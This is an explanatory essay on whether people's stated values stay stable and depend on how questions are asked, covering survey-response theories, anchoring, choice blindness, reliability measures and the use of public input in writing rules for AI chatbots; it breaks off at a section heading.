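# How stable are the values people state, and how far do they depend on how the question is asked?

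## What does it mean for a stated preference to be stable, or to depend on the procedure?

A stated preference is what a person says they prefer or value when asked. Pollsters, economists and moral psychologists collect stated preferences, and more recently so do companies that want public input on how an AI system should behave. A preference is stable if the person gives the same answer when asked again, and it depends on the procedure if the answer changes with the way the question is asked. People sometimes contradict their earlier answers, and sometimes a change in wording or layout changes what they say. Social scientists have studied this for about sixty years.

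Suppose a researcher shows a volunteer descriptions of two patients, side by side, and asks which should get the only available kidney. Patient A would gain 10 years of life from a transplant, has one elderly dependent, has waited 5 years, could work 20 hours a week afterwards and is underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents, has waited 3 years, could work 40 hours and is obese. On Monday the volunteer chooses Patient A. On Friday the volunteer sees the same descriptions with the sides swapped and chooses Patient B. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed people this pair in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They mixed it in with dozens of other pairs and switched the sides at random so that fewer people would notice the repeats. Participants chose Patient A in 53% of all answers.

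### Time, procedure and the group

Both the day and the layout changed between the volunteer's two answers, so we can't tell which change made the difference. Someone who always picks the patient on the left would give the same answer every day for two weeks if the layout never changed, and would look stable. But they would switch answers if the patients swapped sides, even within the same minute. Another volunteer might ignore the layout but, on days when family is on their mind, lean towards the patient who has a dependent. That person would give one answer to both layouts on Monday and the opposite answer to both on Friday.

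To separate the two influences, a study must hold one fixed while varying the other. Boerstler and colleagues came close to this in the larger of their two studies, in which each repeated pair appeared twice per session.

The number of people who change their answers does not determine whether the group's result changes. Suppose 100 people answer on Monday and split 53 to 47 for Patient A. By Friday, ten of A's supporters have switched to B and ten of B's have switched to A. A fifth of the group has changed its answer, but the result is still 53 to 47. If instead only four people change, all from A to B, the result reverses to 49 to 51, even though 96 of the 100 people gave the same answer both times.

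The group's result can also depend on how answers are combined, even when nobody's answer changes. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 US adults vote on statements about how an AI chatbot should behave. They sorted the voters into two opinion groups by voting pattern and scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of agreement in one group by the share in the other. Suppose the groups have 800 and 200 people. If 95% of the large group and 60% of the small one agree with statement X, it has 88% support overall. If 80% and 95% agree with statement Y, it has 83%. X has more supporters, but its score is lower, at 0.57 against 0.76. With the study's final cut-off of 0.723, X would have been left out of the chatbot's rules.

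Speaking order can have a similar effect. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly 6,000 discussions in which AI agents settled on a joint budget. Each agent represented an invented person with a preferred budget, and agents that spoke later pulled the final budget closer to their person's preference. Reordering the speakers would therefore change the outcome even if every preference stayed the same. The people were simulated, so the finding applies to this kind of system, not to human groups in general.

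Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, think none of these results can be singled out as the group's real view, because a collective will does not exist apart from some procedure for representing it. An ordinary poll gathers ready-made opinions on fixed options. A deliberative poll also uses fixed options, but asks people after they have learned about the subject and talked it over. On a platform such as Polis, participants write their own statements and vote on each other's. Revel and Pénigaud still think some procedures are better than others, since a reasonable representation, in their sense, has to respond to real changes in what people want.

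### The terms

A stated preference is one a person reports, as opposed to one their actions suggest. Someone may say that accuracy matters most to them in a chatbot and then give the highest ratings to the friendliest answers. But the preference that actions suggest can also depend on how researchers measure it. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found almost no relation between people's stated priorities and their ratings of AI responses when each quality was measured with a text feature designed as a proxy. The relation was positive when the same qualities were measured through other participants' perceptions.

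An elicitation procedure is everything about how a researcher obtains an answer, including the wording, the order, the information given beforehand and any discussion. Asking who should receive the kidney and asking whom the volunteer would give it to are different procedures.

Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same preference. A volunteer who meets it picks the same patient whichever side of the screen that patient is on. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, splits the requirement into "description invariance", which concerns how the options are described, and "procedure invariance", which concerns how the answer is obtained. The broader definition above covers both, since wording is part of how one asks.

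A changed answer is a breach only if the two versions of the question are equivalent. Swapping the patients left to right changes nothing about them, so a different answer is a clear breach. Changing "should" to "would" is a less clear case, because a person can consistently hold that a hospital should favour Patient A and admit that they would choose B themselves. If the researcher adds on Friday that Patient B used to drink heavily, a new answer is not a breach, because the options have changed.

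A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by describing the same options differently. People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate, though the two figures are equivalent. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, treat such shifts as contrary to rational choice, which requires preferences to stay the same however the options are described (invariance). Tversky and Kahneman had earlier compared these shifts to the way a change of viewpoint can make the smaller of two objects look larger.

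An order effect is a change in someone's answer caused by the order in which questions or options appear. For example, a volunteer might favour Patient B when life expectancy is listed first and Patient A when waiting time is listed first. Order does not always matter, however. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, moving an item up or down the list changed its stated importance by at most 1.4 points, and the overall effect was not significant.

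The response format is the form an answer must take, such as a choice, a rating, a ranking or a price. Slovic describes experiments in which people chose between a bet with a good chance of a modest win and a bet with a small chance of a large win. Many who chose the safer bet then set a higher selling price for the riskier one.

### Why an answer changes

If the layout had no influence and the volunteer still answered differently on Friday, the change could have come about in at least four ways.

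The volunteer may have slipped, by clicking on the wrong patient or misreading a number. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, reanalysed existing ratings of chatbot responses and found that one person had scored the same response 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. The response only repeated the user's message word for word, so the 1 is easy to understand, and the person seems not to have read the response when they gave it 47. In the kidney choices, wrong clicks probably explain little, because Boerstler and colleagues let people in the larger study go back after each choice, and people did so in under 2% of trials. Misreadings are harder to rule out, since someone who had misread a description would have had no reason to go back.

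The volunteer may also have no opinion and have answered only because the form required it. Political scientists call such an answer a non-attitude. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one rater scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and the chatbot's greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Indifference can produce answers that vary in the same way. But a volunteer who has weighed the two patients and judged them equal does have an opinion, which they cannot express on a form with two buttons. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person can choose differently each time and still be following the same rule.

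A different consideration may also have come to mind each day, the elderly dependent on Monday and the ten extra years of life on Friday, even though the volunteer cares about both on both days. A constructed preference is one formed while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret one rater's inconsistent scores this way. The rater gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply to a question about a celebrity's merits as a role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the score would depend on which struck the rater at the time.

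Finally, the volunteer may have thought it over and changed their mind. Someone who has can usually say why, stands by Friday's answer over Monday's, and would apply the new view to other pairs of patients. This case can be hard to tell apart from the previous one. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of kidney choices, reports that two participants changed their opinion on whether dependents matter when interviewers asked for their reasons. That was a reasoned change if the new opinion lasted, but if it was gone a week later, something else had merely come to mind. We can't tell which happened from a single interview.

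The answers alone seldom distinguish these cases, because the record is "A, then B" in all four. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 instances in which a rater had given clearly different scores to an identical exchange, and classed 25 of them as non-attitudes. They distinguish a non-attitude from a constructed preference by the content of the exchange. On their account, nobody has much of a view about a greeting, so erratic scores for one suggest that the rater had no opinion to report. That is a sensible guess, but it is based on the content rather than the scores, and a careless rater could have given the same scores.

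A longer record of answers only partly helps to distinguish a change of mind from noise. A run of A, A, A, B, B, B looks more like a change of mind than A, B, B, A, B, A. But Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed about 400 people through three to five sessions of choosing which patient should get a kidney, and found that many came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics over time. They may have been tired and saving effort, or they may have worked out what they cared about. Anyone using the data would want to discount the later answers in the first case and prefer them in the second, but the choices fit both explanations. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well. That seems right to me, although in the interview study, asking for reasons set off the change.

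 Their remedy is therefore itself a part of the procedure.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that an opinion is settled either, as the person who always picks the left-hand patient shows. Ghafouri and colleagues add the case of a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researchers meant something broader. That rater may answer consistently for years, but to a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask.

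### From answers to rules

An organisation that wants a group's values to guide a decision usually has to choose the people, write the questions, collect and combine the answers, and turn the result into rules. Two projects on AI behaviour did this differently. Huang and colleagues, from the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, used public votes to write principles for training a chatbot. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company used people's rankings of chatbot responses to revise its existing rules.

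| Step | Huang and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the people | About 1,000 US adults, all with some familiarity with generative AI | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, all able to read English |
| Write the questions | 21 starting statements from the researchers, then statements from participants | Prompts selected by the company, each with four possible responses |
| Collect the answers | Agree, disagree or pass | A ranking of the four responses, with reasons |
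| Combine them | Statements with the highest agreement across both opinion groups, up to 95 distinct ideas | A search for gaps between people's rankings and those an AI model produced from the existing rules |
| Turn them into rules | Merging of similar statements and rewording as training instructions | Proposals from researchers and an AI model, then internal review |

People's answers enter at the third step, and others make most of the decisions before and after it. Huang and colleagues did minimal rewording when they turned "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful". OpenAI made a larger change by deriving general rules from rankings of particular responses, and it did not check with the participants that the final proposals reflected what they meant. It also notes that the automated part of its method can give different results with a different AI model.

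These rules form a model specification, a written statement of how an AI model should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the company's version as a target for training and a text that outsiders can read and dispute. Anthropic calls its version a constitution, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes its role in training as crucial. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes labelling each provision of such a document as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that the document records lasting disagreement.

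Human feedback data affect a model more directly. People rate or compare AI responses, and developers use these judgements to train a second model that predicts what people will prefer. They then adjust the AI model towards responses that the second model scores highly. No one has to write a rule, so a slip or a non-attitude can enter training without being written down where somebody might question it.

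## Do people report values they already hold, or form them when asked?

The volunteer who chose Patient A on Monday and Patient B on Friday may have had a settled view that one of the two answers didn't reflect, or may have had no view until asked. If people already hold their values, a better question will measure them more accurately. But if people form their values while answering, two equally good questions may lead the same person to different values, with no earlier value to check them against. Political scientists, psychologists and economists have proposed five accounts of what people do when they answer, and each fits at least some of the evidence.

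### Missing opinions or vague questions

Between 1956 and 1960, researchers asked the same American voters the same policy questions three times, about two years apart. The political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of the answers in 1964. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin. Converse estimated from congressional voting records that about 18 in 20 congressmen would have taken the same side both times.

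People's answers in 1960 resembled their answers from 1956 about as closely as those from 1958. If they had been gradually changing their minds, the 1960 answers should have been closer to the 1958 ones. Converse concluded that a core of the public had fixed opinions, while the rest had no opinion and answered more or less at random. He tested this explanation on a question about whether government or private business should provide housing and electricity, and it fitted the answers almost perfectly. It fitted the answers to other questions less well, which he attributed to a small third group who had really changed their minds.

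If a share *s* of people never change their answer and the rest pick a side by coin flip, the share who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. When 13 in 20 people take the same side twice, *s* is 0.3, so 70% of people would have no opinion on the question. By chance, a quarter of that 70% would still take the same side three times in a row, and they would make up more than a third of all the people who did so.

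Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, reanalysed Converse's results and argued that people do have stable opinions, but that survey questions and answer options are too vague to record them accurately. Someone who mildly favours foreign aid, for example, has to decide whether that amounts to "agree", and may decide differently next time. Achen attributed nearly all the inconsistency in people's answers to this kind of error.

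The same figures can support both conclusions. Achen assumes that each answer is a person's true opinion plus a random error. The correlation between two interviews is then the question's reliability (the share of variation in answers that reflects real differences between people) multiplied by the correlation between the true opinions. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.4 whether the interviews are two years apart or four. If true opinions were drifting, the four-year correlation would be lower. Since it isn't, Achen's assumptions imply that true opinions haven't changed and that only error keeps the correlation below 1. Converse took the same evenness as a sign that people were answering at random.

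Achen also found that people differed only slightly in how well they understood the questions, which is hard to reconcile with a public divided into the informed and the uninformed. But Converse had already looked at people who brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the standard question on that issue were nearly as stable as their party loyalties, so the question worked well enough for people who cared about the subject.

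### Answers put together on the spot

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, found neither explanation satisfactory. By most estimates, "measurement error" made up half or more of the variation in answers to a typical question, and they complained that nobody had said what it consisted of. In their view, most people have reasons for favouring each side of most issues. When asked a question, people average over whichever of these reasons, or "considerations", are on their mind. This depends partly on chance, but people are more likely to draw on what they have thought about recently.

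A teacher in their study emphatically wanted more government spending in May 1987 because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. Converse would have to call this a non-attitude and Achen would have to call it measurement error, but neither description seems right for someone who felt strongly both times.

Suppose 80% of the considerations a person holds about spending favour more of it. If only one comes to mind at each interview, the person will give the same answer in two interviews with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If three come to mind and the person goes with the majority, the probability is 0.81. Well-informed people have more considerations to draw on, so their answers should be more stable, as should anyone's answers about something they deal with every day.

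To test whether people form their views when asked, Zaller and Feldman questioned them about job guarantees, government services and aid to black Americans, and had them say what came to mind. Some people had to talk through the main ideas in a question before answering, and about three quarters of them showed some ambivalence. Others explained their answers only afterward. In this second group, 91% of people whose remarks on job guarantees all pointed the same way gave the same answer a month later, compared with half of those whose remarks were evenly balanced (only seven people). But conflict within one interview predicted almost none of the switching. People who switched had mostly seen one side of the issue each time and hadn't felt torn.

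Roger Tourangeau and colleagues studied how earlier questions affect later answers. People who had mixed feelings about an issue that was important to them shifted by an average of 19 percentage points, while others did not shift. The sampling account predicts this pattern, because an extra consideration can change someone's answer only if their considerations for and against are closely balanced.

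If people answer hastily from too few considerations, making them stop and think should make their answers steadier. This prediction failed, and the least informed people were less steady on all three issues when they had to think first. The comparison was unfair, because only the people who answered in the usual way were explicitly offered the option of saying they had no interest in the issue. Among the least informed, 38% of that group gave no opinion, compared with 4% of those who had to think first, so many of the weakest opinions were excluded from the first group but not the second. Still, Zaller and Feldman point to experiments by the psychologist Timothy Wilson and colleagues in which giving reasons made people's stated attitudes less reliable. Their explanation was that people asked for reasons think of things that are easy to put into words and neglect their feelings.

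People can combine these considerations in different ways. In their work on constructed preferences, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson studied how people choose a method to suit the task. Someone comparing two kidney patients can weigh every characteristic and add up the results, or go by the most important one and ignore the rest. The second method is quicker, and people tend to use such shortcuts more when time is short or there are many options. The same person, with the same facts and concerns, can therefore choose a different patient depending on the method.

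Slovic concluded more broadly that people often have no complete ranking of the options in mind before a researcher asks. If so, their answers should shift in predictable directions when the task changes, which random error could not explain. This happens when people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

### Preferences that people discover

The economist Charles Plott suggested in 1996 that people have consistent preferences but need practice to discover them. On this view, their first choices in an unfamiliar setting are impulsive and partly random. With repetition, feedback and something at stake, they learn what they want and choose accordingly, and later they also learn to expect sensible choices from others. A diner new to a cuisine may order badly on the first visit but know what to order by the tenth. Many of the odd results that psychologists find in laboratories would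 then be due to inexperience.

The table shows what we would expect to see if each account were right. The accounts' proponents did not state all of these predictions.

| Account | Same question again | Equivalent rewording | People with practice | Well-informed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitudes | Some never change, the rest answer at random | No effect on people with opinions | No steadier unless they form an opinion | Much steadier |
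| Measurement error | Answers scatter around a fixed opinion | Clearer wording reduces the scatter | Little difference | About as steady as others |
| Mixed considerations | Answers vary around a stable average | Shifts, mainly among the ambivalent | Steadier on things they often think about | Steadier |
| Constructed preferences | Steady only if the task stays the same | Shifts in predictable directions | Steadier, but possibly at an arbitrary value | Steadier if they have a ready answer |
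| Discovered preferences | Erratic at first, then steady | Shifts that fade with practice | Steady, wherever they started | Steadier only if they have learned by choosing |

All five accounts allow for some switching, but they disagree about well-informed people and about the effect of practice. The measurement-error account predicts that well-informed people will differ little from others. Practice should lead people to the same values wherever they start if they are discovering preferences they already hold, but if they are constructing those preferences, it may only make their answers consistent with wherever they happened to start.

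### Knowledge and chance

For decades, studies gave mixed results on whether well-informed people's answers are more stable. *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) argues that researchers had been measuring the wrong kind of knowledge. The study used data from 475 Americans who answered the same four economic questions in 1972 and 1976, and averaged each person's answers so that random errors would partly cancel out. General political knowledge made only a modest difference, with correlations between the two years of 0.57 to 0.67. Knowing where the presidential candidates stood made a large difference. The correlation was 0.88 for people who put the candidates on the correct sides of all four issues and 0.36 for people who did so on none.

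If vague wording were the main cause, averaging should have helped both groups, but the second group remained very inconsistent. This is good evidence against Achen's account, at least for party politics. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

The people who gave stable answers did not necessarily have stored opinions. Most of them agreed with their party, and Freeder and colleagues accept that some may have made up an answer on the spot by recalling the party's position. Answers formed afresh each time will still be stable if they always start from the same cue.

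Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, think that missing opinions and bad questions both explain too little. In 53 surveys they asked people the same two-way question twice in one sitting, usually about which of two described candidates to prefer, with other questions in between. On average 23% changed their answer. Removing known faults from four standard questions made no significant difference to how often people switched. Neither did putting the same extra question before both versions, which should have brought similar considerations to mind each time. (Zaller and Feldman could reply that chance also affects what comes to mind.)

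Jenke and King attribute much of the switching to randomness in human choice. In one experiment, they told people that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and Candidate B a one in four chance. People then voted for four offices. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of picking the better candidate, but 45% of people did not. Seven more versions gave similar results, including some that checked whether people had understood. However, some voters may have been hedging, and being told which candidate is probably better for you is quite different from holding a value.

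The 23% could arise if 46% of people answered as if by coin flip and the rest never wavered, or if everyone had a favourite and chose it 87% of the time. In the second case, everyone has an opinion, but no one's is fully settled. Jenke and King acknowledge that answers like these can't distinguish lasting preferences from ones formed when needed. Experimenters can learn more by manipulating the starting point of an answer.

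### An arbitrary first number

In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec tested whether an arbitrary number could change how much people would pay for a product. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each one at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to pay real money. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered about three times as much as those in the bottom fifth. For a cordless keyboard, for example, they offered $56 compared with $16. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the fine wine than for the ordinary one.

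In another experiment, researchers asked people how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. An opening question mentioned either 10 cents or 50 cents. People who saw the higher figure consistently asked for more than those who saw the lower one, and both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. The researchers called this "coherent arbitrariness" because the first price is arbitrary but later ones vary sensibly relative to it.

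Viewed alone, one person's prices would look like orderly preferences, even if they were arbitrary. Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, survives rewording, predicts behaviour and fits with related attitudes. An arbitrary price could pass the tests of stability, behaviour and fit. Only changing how the question is asked, such as by using a different first number, would expose it. The noise experiment is a problem for Plott, because the two groups' prices did not converge as people heard more of the noise.

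Later attempts to repeat these results have had mixed success. In 2010, Oscar Bergman and colleagues reproduced the effect on prices for consumer goods, although it was weaker in people who scored higher on a reasoning test. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects for ordinary goods and lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. In 2020, Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof found no effect on how people valued a bottle of wine when they could see that the first number was random.

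An irrelevant number can change the prices people state, but not reliably, and a threefold difference is not typical. Even where the effect is real, it may reflect uncertainty about dollar amounts more than about what people want. A student may know that they prefer the fine wine but have no idea how many dollars it is worth to them, and so use whatever number is at hand. In that case, the student already held the preference that determines which wine they price higher, but made up the dollar amounts when asked.

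### Reasons for a choice that nobody made

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. People noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of these trials. Many who missed it confidently explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

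Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg extended the method to moral attitudes in 2012. People marked how far they agreed with statements on a paper form, and a trick in the form then reversed the meaning of some statements. When people went back over their answers, they spotted between a third and a half of the reversals. In many other cases, they argued for the opposite of what they had marked a few minutes earlier.

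Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people object when their choices are swapped, using the kind of judgement that developers collect to train AI models. Fifty people each read 20 pairs of chatbot responses and picked the better one in each pair. For ten of the pairs, they were then shown one response as their choice and asked to justify it. In four of those ten, it was actually the response they had rejected. People did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps. One person had chosen an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, but was shown a shorter one that described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest thing in the sky after the sun and moon. They praised the shorter answer as specific and accurate.

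These people may still have had a preference, because noticing a swap requires more than having one. They had just read both responses, so both would have looked familiar, and the page showed only one of them, without its identifying letter. A person can sincerely prefer one of two similar paragraphs and forget which it was. They may also trust the website more than their memory, or notice the swap and not bother to complain. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly said that this was not their choice. Eleven people did so at least once, and nine others never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Some of the written reasons also fitted the response the person had originally picked better than the one on the screen, so these people had kept something of their first judgement.

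Many of the choices may also have been close. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A more direct test would show people the original pair again some days later. If they picked the same response much more often than chance, they had a preference, whether or not they had noticed the swap; otherwise, their first choice was probably arbitrary.

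Some related findings suggest that answering can create a preference. Wu cites studies in which people tended to favour a face after the experimenter falsely told them they had chosen it. Wu also cites studies in which experimenters secretly reversed people's answers on political issues, which shifted how those people intended to vote. False feedback would not change a fixed preference, so these people seem to have worked out what they liked partly from what they believed they had said.

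Choice blindness also weakens the case for collecting people's reasons to distinguish a change of mind from noise, as Keswani and colleagues recommended. People can give a fluent reason for a choice they never made, so a reason by itself is weak evidence that the choice came from their values.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

On familiar questions, people often already hold the values they report. In Converse's interviews, party loyalty was far more stable than any opinion on policy, and opinions about jobs and race were generally more stable than those about foreign aid. People also noticed reversals of their moral attitudes more often than swaps of faces or chatbot responses, though the tricks differed enough that the comparison is rough. Zaller later wrote that his own book on the formation of public opinion had neglected attitudes that political leaders do little to shape, such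 as racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes. Questions like these best fit an account in which people have lasting attitudes, with some error or mixed feelings.

On unfamiliar questions, the evidence favours the idea that people form their values when asked, though some who have never thought about the subject have no view at all. Jenke and King found that answers almost never changed when people were asked their gender again, but 53% changed when people were asked again to place themselves on a seven-point scale between tougher environmental rules and less burden on business. Part of that gap comes from the scale, which gives people more ways to change their answer. But the question also requires a position that few people have had any reason to work out.

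Many moral questions involve familiar concerns but unfamiliar trade-offs. Most people already care about family and about saving years of life, but very few have had to decide how many extra years for one patient outweigh another patient's elderly dependent. They have to work out that trade-off when asked, so it should be the part of their answer that is easiest to influence. Practice might help, but unlike Plott's diner, who finds out whether the meal was good, someone choosing between two imaginary patients gets no feedback on the choice.

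An answer formed on the spot can still be informative. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers response A to response B in 75% of contexts. They regard this as a weak preference that a developer can reasonably use, unless the variation comes from something like wording or the order of presentation. But someone has to ask the person more than once to measure that percentage.

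## How is the stability of a preference measured?

The same answers can look fairly stable or close to random, depending on the measure. Suppose a volunteer faces the same kidney choice ten times and picks Patient A seven times and Patient B three times. Their most common answer makes up 70% of the total. But two of the ten answers drawn at random will differ 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips. Anyone comparing studies of stability therefore needs to know which measure each study used.

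| Measure | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Switching rate | Questions with two different answers ÷ questions asked twice | Two answers per question |
| Response stability | Times the person gave their most common answer ÷ times they answered | Many answers to one question |
| Cohen's kappa (κ) | (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e), where *P*o is the share of answers that match and *P*e is the share expected to match by chance | Two rounds of choices, when some answers are much more common than others |
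| Test-retest correlation (*r*) | Covariance of first and second answers ÷ product of their standard deviations | Ratings or prices from many people |
| Intraclass correlation | Variance between people ÷ total variance | Ratings or prices, on two or more occasions |

### Counting changed answers

The simplest measure is the switching rate, the share of choices that change when people make the same comparison again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot responses, only one of which drew on stored personal information about them. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, so the switching rate was 32%, counting any moves to "about the same" as switches. People who had first called a response "much better" preferred it again 74% of the time, compared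 with 59% for "slightly better". The researchers therefore trained and tested their model only on the stronger preferences, although with so few comparisons the gap could be due to chance.

A switching rate counts every change equally, whatever its size. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. Eight of 24 overall ratings changed, a switching rate of one third. The average change across all 24 was 0.33 points, so each of the eight must have moved by a single point. The switching rate would have been the same if all eight had gone from 1 to 5.

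Response stability suits questions that people answer many times. With two options it can't fall below 0.5, because one answer must make up at least half the total. But someone who flips a coin each time will usually score higher. Ten flips split evenly only about a quarter of the time, and the more common side comes up 6.2 times on average, so the average score is about 0.62. It is 0.66 with six flips and 0.75 with two. Keswani and colleagues showed each repeated pair twice per session, so someone flipping coins would have averaged 0.66 after three sessions and 0.62 after five. People who left early would therefore look slightly steadier than equally erratic people who stayed.

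Stability, the probability that a person gives their usual answer, is easy to confuse with switching, the probability that their answers differ on two occasions. A person who gives one answer with probability *p* will switch with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 24% if *p* is 0.86. A study that reports 86% stability and another that reports 24% switching may therefore have found the same thing. For a group, the conversion also depends on how much people differ in stability. If half the group never changes and the other half gives its usual answer 72% of the time, average stability is still 86%, but answers differ on only 20% of pairs of occasions.

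### Allowing for chance

Some of a person's answers match on two occasions only because the person gives nearly the same answer to everything. Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this kind of match when two people label the same items. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains kappa as comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected from how often each person uses each label. A researcher can apply kappa to one person by treating Monday's answers and Friday's answers as if they came from two people.

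Suppose someone responds to the same 100 statements on Monday and Friday, agrees with 95 each time, and gives matching answers to 90. They reject five statements each day, with no overlap. Picking 95 statements at random each day would produce matches on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, on average. Their 90 matches are slightly fewer than that, so kappa is slightly below zero. If they had agreed with half the statements each day, the same 90 matches would give a kappa of 0.8.

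Kappa can also be too low when people's opinions are lopsided, and sometimes it is undefined. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of when an AI system should apply a user's remembered preferences, two people agreed on all 400 judgments about whether a preference was still valid. The study gives no kappa for this, because when everyone uses the same label throughout, chance agreement is 100% and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. It makes sense to report the plain percentage of agreement as well. For graded answers, a weighted version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses.

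### Comparing people's scores

For ratings and prices, researchers often correlate people's first answers with their second. Suppose four people rate a proposal at 20, 40, 60 and 80 on Monday, and at 40, 60, 80 and 100 on Friday. All four ratings rose by 20 points, but the test-retest correlation is a perfect 1, because adding the same amount to everyone's rating doesn't change the correlation.

The intraclass correlation is 0.77 in a version that counts that shift as disagreement and 1 in a version that ignores it. James lists six versions, some for a single rating and others for the average of several. Averages are more reliable because random errors partly cancel out. If single answers have a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has a reliability of 0.75.

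Both kinds of correlation also depend on how much people differ from each other. Suppose random error adds a variance of 100 to everyone's ratings. In a divided town where true opinions have a variance of 400, the intraclass correlation is 400/500, or 0.8. In a town where people mostly agree and the variance of true opinions is 100, it is 100/200, or 0.5, even though people there answer just as consistently. Alwin (1989), in *Problems in the estimation and interpretation of the reliability of survey data*, therefore treats reliability as a property of the population as well as the question.

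A seven-point scale can have a higher switching rate than a yes-or-no question and still be more reliable. The extra points give people more chances to change their answer, but they also record finer differences between people. Alwin and Krosnick, in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions and found that those with more response options tended to be more reliable.

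### Separating error from real change

A test-retest correlation of 0.6 could mean that people's opinions stayed the same but the question measured them badly, or that the question measured them perfectly but their opinions changed. Two rounds of interviews, or "waves", aren't enough to distinguish these cases. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that three waves are enough under certain assumptions.

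On Achen's assumptions, the correlation between any two waves is the question's reliability multiplied by the stability of true opinions over that interval:

- first and second waves: *r*₁₂ = reliability × *s*₁₂
- second and third waves: *r*₂₃ = reliability × *s*₂₃
- first and third waves: *r*₁₃ = reliability × *s*₁₂ × *s*₂₃

Here *s* is the correlation between people's true opinions in the two waves. Error lowers all three correlations equally, but real change builds up over time, so it lowers the third most. Multiplying the first two correlations and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities and leaves the reliability.

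If the correlation is 0.6 between adjacent waves and 0.5 between the first and third, reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.72. The stability of true opinions is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 over each interval, and about 0.69 from the first wave to the third. A reliability of 0.72 would be respectable for an opinion question, since *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* cites averages of 0.66 to 0.68 for non-factual questions and 0.85 for factual questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey.

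The method assumes that reliability is the same in every wave and that a person's error in one wave is unrelated to their error in another. It also assumes that the first opinion affects the third only through the second, which would be false if people who drift from a long-held view tend to return to it.

David and James Wiley proposed a different first assumption in 1970. They argued that error comes from the question, so the amount of error should stay constant, while reliability can change if people's opinions spread out or converge. Suppose the variance of the answers is 80, 100 and 140 in the three waves, with the same correlations as before. Both methods put reliability at 0.72 in the middle wave, which makes the error variance 28. If the error variance is the same in every wave, reliability is 1 − 28/80 = 0.65 in the first and 1 − 28/140 = 0.80 in the third. Alwin doubts that error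 depends only on the question, since the people answering also affect it, and says Heise's assumption is often more realistic.

The estimates are fragile. If the correlation between the first and third waves were 0.45 instead of 0.5, Heise's reliability would rise from 0.72 to 0.80, and a difference of 0.05 in the correlation could easily arise by chance in a sample of 200 people. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that chance variation is especially large when opinions are unstable, and that minor departures from the assumed pattern of change can badly distort the result.

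### What counts as error

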